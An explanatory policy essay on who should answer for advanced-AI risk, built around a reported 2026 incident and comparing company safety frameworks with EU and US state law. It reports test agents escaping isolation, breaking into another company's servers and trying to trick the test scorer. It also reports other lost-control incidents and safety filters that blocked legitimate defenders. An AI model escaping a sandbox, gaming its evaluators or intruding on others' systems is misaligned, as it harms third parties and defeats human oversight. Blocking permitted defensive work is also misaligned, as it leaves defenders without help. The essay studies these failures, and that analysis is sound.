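# Who should be responsible for the risks of advanced AI, and can the companies building it be believed on how they manage them?

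## What responsibility for AI risk means

The companies that train the most capable AI models promise large benefits and warn that the models could also do grave harm. Responsibility for AI risk covers who should prevent that harm, who should have to explain it if it happens, and who should pay for it. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face is a useful first case because its facts are fairly well established and the harm came from a developer's own testing (a developer, here, is a company that trains AI models).

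### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In September, when the chipmaker Nvidia announced a deal to buy the company, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients.

Early in July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them a set of security problems called ExploitGym, a few so hard that the experts who built the test suspected they had no solution. The models ran as agents, meaning they took long series of actions with little human direction. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI left off the filters that keep its public products from attempting dangerous cyber work. It relied on isolating the test from the internet, but the agents got online and broke into Hugging Face's servers, as OpenAI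 (2026) acknowledged in a public statement on July 21.

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to study the attack on Hugging Face, counted about 700 agents taking part. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered their findings and OpenAI's own technical report in late August. The attack ran from about July 9 to July 13. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the length of the whole campaign as about four and a half days, with the agents active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half.

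Hugging Face staff detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a monitoring system that uses AI models to sort security alerts. They disclosed it on July 16 in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then they had reported the attack to law enforcement, but they did not know whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to Forlini's account of the technical report, an internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19, staff found evidence on July 20 that their own agents were the attackers, and the company said so publicly on July 21.

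The agents did modest damage. They opened five customer datasets and, according to Dubach, also reached an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software its users download, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI later found that the agents had also entered one account on each of four other online services.

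### Three duties

OpenAI was the obvious party to prevent the attack. It designed the test, chose to run it without the usual filters, and was the only party able to watch the agents while they worked. It also had some warning. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had dealt with a related internal security incident on July 4, days before the attack, and OpenAI conceded in August that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, was puzzled that any leading developer would not watch its agents' logs all the time. "That sounds like 101 of agent monitoring," he told Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*.

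People disagree, though, about what kind of failure it was. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment, TechSpot reported. Delangue called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents and wanted the whole field to respond. One company can address human error by running its tests more carefully, but if Delangue is right, every developer that tests capable agents faces the same problem, and somebody has to set a standard for all of them. His view has some support, because Anthropic, a rival developer, found three similar cases when it reviewed its own records. There was probably both a badly configured test and an industry-wide problem. Hugging Face also had weaknesses to fix. Any online platform owes its users decent security, although this one had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

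OpenAI should also do most of the explaining of what happened, since it held the agents' records. Who should pay is much less settled. Hugging Face cleaned up after the breach. Delangue said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and he did not ask for damages. He asked for complete traces of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers could build better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when TechSpot covered them at the end of July.

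Responsibility for AI risk can mean three separate duties: to prevent harm, to answer for it, and to compensate the people who suffer it. One party can carry all three, but need not. For example, an insurer compensates for fires it could not have prevented, and a regulator may have a duty to prevent accidents without having to compensate victims. People who say that AI companies "should be responsible" may mean any of these duties, so two people who seem to agree can want quite different things. Someone can consistently argue that developers should handle prevention because they understand the models best, and that someone else should question them after any harm.

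### Answering for harm

The duty to answer is the vaguest of these, and political scientists have done the most to define it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in 2007 that accountability had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it more narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

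Under this definition, an actor must give its account to a particular forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, so a statement to the world at large does not qualify. The actor must be under an obligation to do so, though the obligation can be informal or even voluntarily assumed. Consequences must be possible but need not occur. Bovens argues that this possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. He interprets consequences broadly to include a wrecked reputation as well as fines and court orders, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Openness helps because a forum needs information, but it is not enough to meet this definition.

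Bovens was writing about officials in the European Union, who have parliaments and auditors above them by design. A private company has shareholders and courts, but beyond those its forum is often unclear. After the break-in, OpenAI gave an explanation in public statements, but to no forum in particular. METR and Redwood Research came closer to being one. They questioned OpenAI's staff, read about 1,300 records of agents' activity and published their own judgement. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, and they could impose no penalty beyond bad publicity. On July 31 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing, but their party was then in the minority and could not compel an answer. A court can do everything on Bovens's list, and in November California's attorney general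 sued OpenAI over the incident, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Many people nonetheless praised OpenAI for its candour, treating accountability as a virtue rather than a mechanism. Bovens draws this distinction in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. The virtue is a quality for which people admire an organisation, and the mechanism is an arrangement under which a forum can hold it to account. A company can have plenty of the virtue but be subject to very little of the mechanism, and it can then stop being candid whenever candour is against its interests.

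Bovens's definition also suggests tests for the answers themselves. Here, a statement about risk counts as a credible answer if it is specific, if others can check it, and if the speaker would face consequences if it proved false. OpenAI's statements about the incident met these tests unevenly. On July 21 it wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was accurate, but it gave no date, and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught the attack as it happened. The August report gave the dates, which showed that the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. The disclosure about four accounts on four other services was specific, but OpenAI did not name the services, so outsiders could not verify it.

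The best example of checking concerns why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first said they did it to steal the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research read the agents' records and concluded that most had gone in to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers. This is worse because it was an attempt to deceive the people running the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected its explanation without access to its files.

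Listeners have little reason to believe a company that loses nothing by being wrong. OpenAI did have something to lose, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the share price.

### Who could carry the duties, and for which harms

Several parties play a part in how an AI model affects the world. The developer trains the model. A deployer puts it into a product or uses it in its own work, as a bank does when it builds a customer-service agent on another company's model. The user gives the instructions. An outside auditor checks the developer's claims against a stated standard. An insurer can demand precautions before agreeing to cover losses. The state writes the rules, enforces them and runs the courts, and it tends to bear the costs that nobody else can meet. In July, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and no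 outside user was involved, which makes the case unusually simple. In an ordinary commercial setting, the model, the product and the instructions would come from three different parties, and each could blame the others.

Who should be responsible also depends on the kind of harm. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. Hugging Face at first thought it might be dealing with an attacker who had tricked a commercial model out of its restrictions, or who was running a freely downloadable model that had none. In such a case, most of the blame belongs to the attacker. The developer may still be responsible for prevention, since it can train a model to refuse, but refusals can also block defenders. When staff at Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish investigators from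 intruders. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own machines. A rule that makes developers responsible for every misuse would push them towards stricter filters, which would also hinder defenders.

Accidents and loss of control are harms that nobody intended. They include cases of misalignment, such as the Hugging Face break-in, in which an AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend. Attention therefore shifts to whoever could have foreseen and contained the failure. During internal testing, that is the developer. Once a model is in commercial use, it may be the deployer, who decides which accounts and files an agent can access. The law on this is unsettled. Forlini said it is unclear whether agents like OpenAI's count as extensions of the company or as entities in their own right.

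Diffuse social harm is different because no private party naturally has the duty to compensate for it. Suppose thousands of employers each use AI to hire somewhat fewer junior staff, and a generation of graduates finds it hard to start a career. No employer has broken a rule, and no graduate could show which model kept them out of which job. If anyone compensates them, it will be the state, through taxes, benefits and retraining. The developers' part may amount to little more than publishing honest data about how people use their products.

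### Why the question is hard

Developers know far more about their models than anyone who might question them, which economists call information asymmetry. It affected every stage of the July incident. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions from its own logs but could not tell whose agents had taken them. The Decoder reported that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. This would narrow the gap, although the companies would still keep the logs themselves.

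The developer's knowledge has limits too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now capable in so many ways that one can lose track "of any one dimension that they're actually very capable at" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). So even the best-informed party can be badly informed, and its honest answers can be wrong. The usual remedy for information asymmetry is to make the party that knows more disclose what it knows, but that party may have nothing to disclose, as was the case with OpenAI in the week after the attack.

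The other difficulty is that much of the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. In *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, Ticong asks who should pay when one company's experiment creates work and risk for an organisation that never agreed to participate.

Who bears the harm matters for prevention as well as for fairness. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by *p*. The precaution is worth taking for society as a whole when *c* is less than *pH*, but a developer that expects to bear only a share *s* of the harm gains from it only when *c* is less than *spH*. In a hypothetical case, a precaution costs $10 million and removes a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss. It saves society $50 million on average, so it is worth taking. A developer that expects to bear a tenth of the loss would save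 only $5 million on average, so it would decline the precaution even if it were neither reckless nor dishonest.

The real costs are in the range where such sums could matter. OpenAI's new safeguards for training and testing add about 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune (2026), though the company said they were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also bore some of the harm itself. Experts told Forlini that the computing for its investigation was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and its reputation also suffered, so the share *s* was well above zero. It was probably higher than it would be in many future cases, because Hugging Face is a prominent company with the skill to trace an attack and the standing to make public demands. A small firm might never find out whose agents had been in its systems, and so could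 not claim compensation.

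## The case for leaving risk management to developers

A developer that expects to bear only part of the harm has too little reason to prevent it. Even so, many people would leave prevention mostly to developers because they doubt that anyone else could do it better. They argue that developers see dangers first, have the skill and access to fix them, and can change a policy in weeks, while changing a law can take years.

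### Knowledge, access and speed

OpenAI's tests of a model called Astra show how early a developer can know about a danger. In August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI concluded from a few days of testing and expert opinion that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its own scheme. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A regulator without access to the model would have had to wait for the announcement.

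Developers can also act on what they find by retraining a model, filtering its answers, restricting who uses it or holding it back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk is therefore not fixed. Whether someone can build a biological weapon with a model's help depends on the safeguards the developer installed and how it tested them.

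Anthropic has some evidence that it is good at this work. In February it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who search for them for rewards. It met the goal in October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic judged its own result, but few organisations without the model and its filters could have attempted the work.

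One argument for leaving risk management to developers is that they can change their rules faster than governments can. Meta wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it wants its protections to "keep pace" with its models. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. When readers pointed out that a phrase in the February version was ambiguous, the company published a clearer one 37 days later. By contrast, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. However, companies can loosen their rules just as quickly.

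The US administration also wants developers to manage the risks. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). ABC News found that investors and founders in San Francisco were delighted (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

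These reasons differ from the developers' own. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or who mainly wants American companies to stay ahead, can favour self-policing without believing that developers are good at it. Sacks wants some outside discipline, but through product liability (lawsuits over defective products) rather than officials who approve models in advance, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Developers would then be responsible for preventing harm, and courts would decide who pays for any that occurs.

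The developers themselves mostly do not argue that risk management should be left entirely to them. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and has since proposed laws that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the pace of development. OpenAI acknowledges in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has abilities no company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. These companies want to manage risk themselves, but within limits that somebody else would eventually set.

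The July break-in counts against the claim that developers see dangers first, since Hugging Face's staff noticed the agents before OpenAI did. Early knowledge also helps little if managers ignore it. According to a New York Times report that Basu summarised, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### From voluntary pledges to safety frameworks

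In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues. They did not specify what test result should stop a release.

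Developers filled that gap, at least on paper, with safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a framework it called "a living document", and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

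That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Meta wrote its first framework "in line with" these commitments, and Google DeepMind (2025) called them an important step. METR later counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Governments therefore helped spread these frameworks, though no law yet required them.

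GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is a good argument for letting developers go first, because they had tried out the rules before anyone had to obey them. It also means the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

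Federal arrangements have stayed voluntary. In August 2026 the leading companies left a White House meeting with a new voluntary framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but the government kept its rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The September accord between Trump and six AI companies is public but only a page long. Its signers accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, though *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. It would also be hard to show that a company had broken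 such a general promise.

### How Anthropic's framework works

The safety frameworks go into much more detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example because it covers every stage from naming a hazard to publishing the results. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. It names four hazards: AI that helps people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps them invent new ones, misaligned AI that sabotages important work, and AI that automates research. Automated research worries Anthropic partly because AI that speeds up AI development could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

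A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates to at least double its earlier pace, automation is plausibly a major cause, and further acceleration is likely.

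Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it. Progress that year is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, so a year at double the pace would bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress. In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

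Anthropic does not fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it thinks the science is too immature. Its staff collect evidence from their own evaluations and from outsiders, then argue that the model has or has not crossed it. This leaves a lot to judgement. In February, when Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, it admitted that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

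To make automated research safer, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious conduct by staff or models. It will also examine its models' behaviour systematically and fund ambitious security research. Its safeguards against known weapons are more concrete and already in place. They include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

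Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do considerably more than these plans require. At the automated-research threshold, every developer should be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. Each developer should also have controls that its own chief executive could not easily get around. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but it will not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

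In a risk report, Anthropic's experts present evidence and argue that the risk from the company's models is at a stated level. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create.

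Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It can remove sensitive material but must disclose each cut, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the cuts would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish its criticisms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight numbered claims about misalignment alone, and it includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment.

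The policy is substantial and requires Anthropic to explain itself regularly. But the company chooses the tests, interprets the results and usually makes the final decision, so an outsider could object to a release but not stop it.

### How the other frameworks differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches "high" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development too. This is why the Astra announcement mattered before the model was on sale. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has separate thresholds for cyberattacks.

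OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, a change reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the danger.

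Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. In September 2025 Google extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation, meaning AI that can systematically change people's beliefs or behaviour. Google DeepMind aims to tell the authorities if a model reaches one of these levels and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement overall, with a stricter security standard, but found its new section on governance thin.

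In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta first identifies specific catastrophic outcomes, then assesses whether a model could help cause them. The current version, from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's first framework did not cover loss of control, so the hazards it covers are now closer to those its rivals cover.

### What binds a company from inside

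A company that writes its own rules needs someone inside who can make it follow them. One approach is the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's business adopted it in October 2025. It protects directors who give up profit for safety, but does little to make them do so. People harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce the directors' duty, because Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders with a minimum holding.

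Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the Trust so that they would eventually choose a majority of the board. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and they approve the reviewers. In Bovens's terms the Trust is a forum, since it can question the company's managers, judge their answers and, in time, replace the directors above them. However, the board can change the safety policy without the Trust's consent as long as it consults the Trust first, and under the original design a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

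At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. It held about a quarter of the shares when OpenAI adopted this structure, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Formally, the committee has more power over a single release than Anthropic's trustees do. But the boards of the Foundation and the business began with nearly the same members, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

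OpenAI's history also gives reason to doubt that formal powers are enough to control a company. In November 2023 the directors of its non-profit used their legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

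Employees can also push a company towards caution. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Their concerns may carry weight because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. However, the OpenAI staff who defended Sam Altman in 2023 stood to gain from the company's growth, so they are not a neutral check.

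Google and Meta are ordinary public companies with no equivalent of the Trust or the Foundation, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Selling shares to the public can add to commercial pressure, and Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". A public sale can also make a company more candid, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

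### The problem of competition

The main objection to leaving risk management to developers is that even a well-governed company has competitors. Anthropic argues in its own policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gave this as its reason for dropping, in February 2026, an earlier promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did.

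In a hypothetical example of this pressure, companies A and B each earn $100 million when both keep a safeguard. A company that drops it saves $20 million. If only one drops it, that company also takes $30 million of business from its slower rival, but it can expect to lose $55 million through accidents and bad publicity. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other, and each can expect to lose only $30 million because customers have no more careful company to turn to.

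| Earnings in $ millions | B keeps the safeguard | B drops the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 95 |
| **A drops the safeguard** | A 95, B 70 | A 90, B 90 |

If A is sure that B will keep the safeguard, A should keep it too, because keeping it is worth 100 to A and dropping it is worth 95. If A expects B to drop it, A should do the same, because dropping it is then worth 90 and keeping it is worth 70. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B keeping the safeguard. On average, keeping it is worth 100*q* + 70(1 − *q*) to A, and dropping it is worth 95*q* + 90(1 − *q*). Keeping it is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.8.

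B faces the same calculation. Unless something binds its rival, each company has to be more than 80% confident that the other will keep the safeguard to justify keeping its own. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful can therefore both drop the safeguard and end up with $90 million each. The table also leaves out the harm to everyone else, which would be an externality.

This argument depends heavily on the $55 million cost. If it were $45 million, a company that dropped the safeguard alone would earn $105 million, so it would drop the safeguard even if its rival were bound to keep it. Only a rule that bound both companies would then help. Much of the disagreement about self-policing is about how large this cost is.

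Amodei thinks reputation gives developers a large incentive to manage risks well. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one company spread to the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. He concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. The rapid spread of safety frameworks fits his account, but the Seoul summit also pushed companies to adopt them, so it is hard to tell how much reputation contributed. Better evidence is that companies sometimes accept a disadvantage their competitors don't share. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general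 release of new advanced models in November.

Customers can add to the pressure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". A bank, for example, has good reason to avoid a model that might leak its data. But customers mostly pay for their own safety. A bank gains little from a filter that stops strangers from designing a virus, and may object if the filter blocks harmless requests. Market pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for the catastrophic risks that the frameworks cover.

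Companies can also make their commitments conditional on what their rivals do. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a model over the automated-research threshold, it will delay development if necessary until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. In the example, a promise like this could keep both companies at $100 million if each believed the other.

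Neither promise covers the hardest case, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its requirements lets it weaken its safeguards in that case. GovAI worried that other developers would respond to Anthropic's February rewrite by weakening their own frameworks. Conditional promises also depend on each company knowing what the others are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions have been met.

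## The case for government rules and enforcement

Developers' own promises are weakest when a careless rival is close behind, so a government can require every company to keep the same safeguard. Supporters of government-led prevention also point out that a state can force companies to hand over information and can step in before irreversible harm occurs.

### What only a state can do

In the example of companies A and B, A earns $90 million if both drop the safeguard and only $70 million if it alone keeps it. Suppose a government fines any company that drops it. If a company expects to pay more than $20 million in fines, it does better by keeping the safeguard whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. This holds even in the version where accidents and bad publicity cost too little to restrain either company. The expected fine is the actual fine multiplied by the chance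 that regulators catch the violation, so if they catch half of all violations, the actual fine has to be above $40 million.

California has used its legal powers to obtain information about AI incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month. According to the lawsuit he filed in November, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27. The court has not yet tested these figures, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to the state.

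The argument about irreversible harm has become more urgent as developers use AI to build AI. In late November the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was evidence this was accelerating development, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). If AI did begin to improve itself without human direction, a lawsuit afterwards might be of little use.

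Burnham concluded that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should also be used for purposes such as science and medicine, and kept out of the hands of bad actors. Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" along these lines when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

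A week earlier the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither man has yet proposed binding rules of his own. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them his institute's help with testing. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

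Public opinion seems to favor government rules. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults from a panel that Gallup recruits by random sampling. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while about 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question is a good one because respondents had to weigh rules against speed. But it combines safety with data security, and people who want rules may still disagree about who should write them. The survey also predates the incidents of summer 2026.

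### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model (including by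 trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

These duties are vague, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The Code also defines "undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act.

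The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. In the example above, a fine of that size would give the company a financial reason to keep the $20 million safeguard as long as regulators caught more than one violation in fifteen. But the Commission has held these powers for only four months, so companies have little experience to help them decide whether to take the powers seriously.

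### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

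A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and manages the dangers of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

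SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That ban makes a large developer's statements more credible, because it now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a company that saved $20 million by dropping a safeguard would still profit unless a court counted at least 20 violations.

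The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the law a close copy of California's. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and makes large developers pay for it. Large developers must file a statement identifying their main owners before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

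| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
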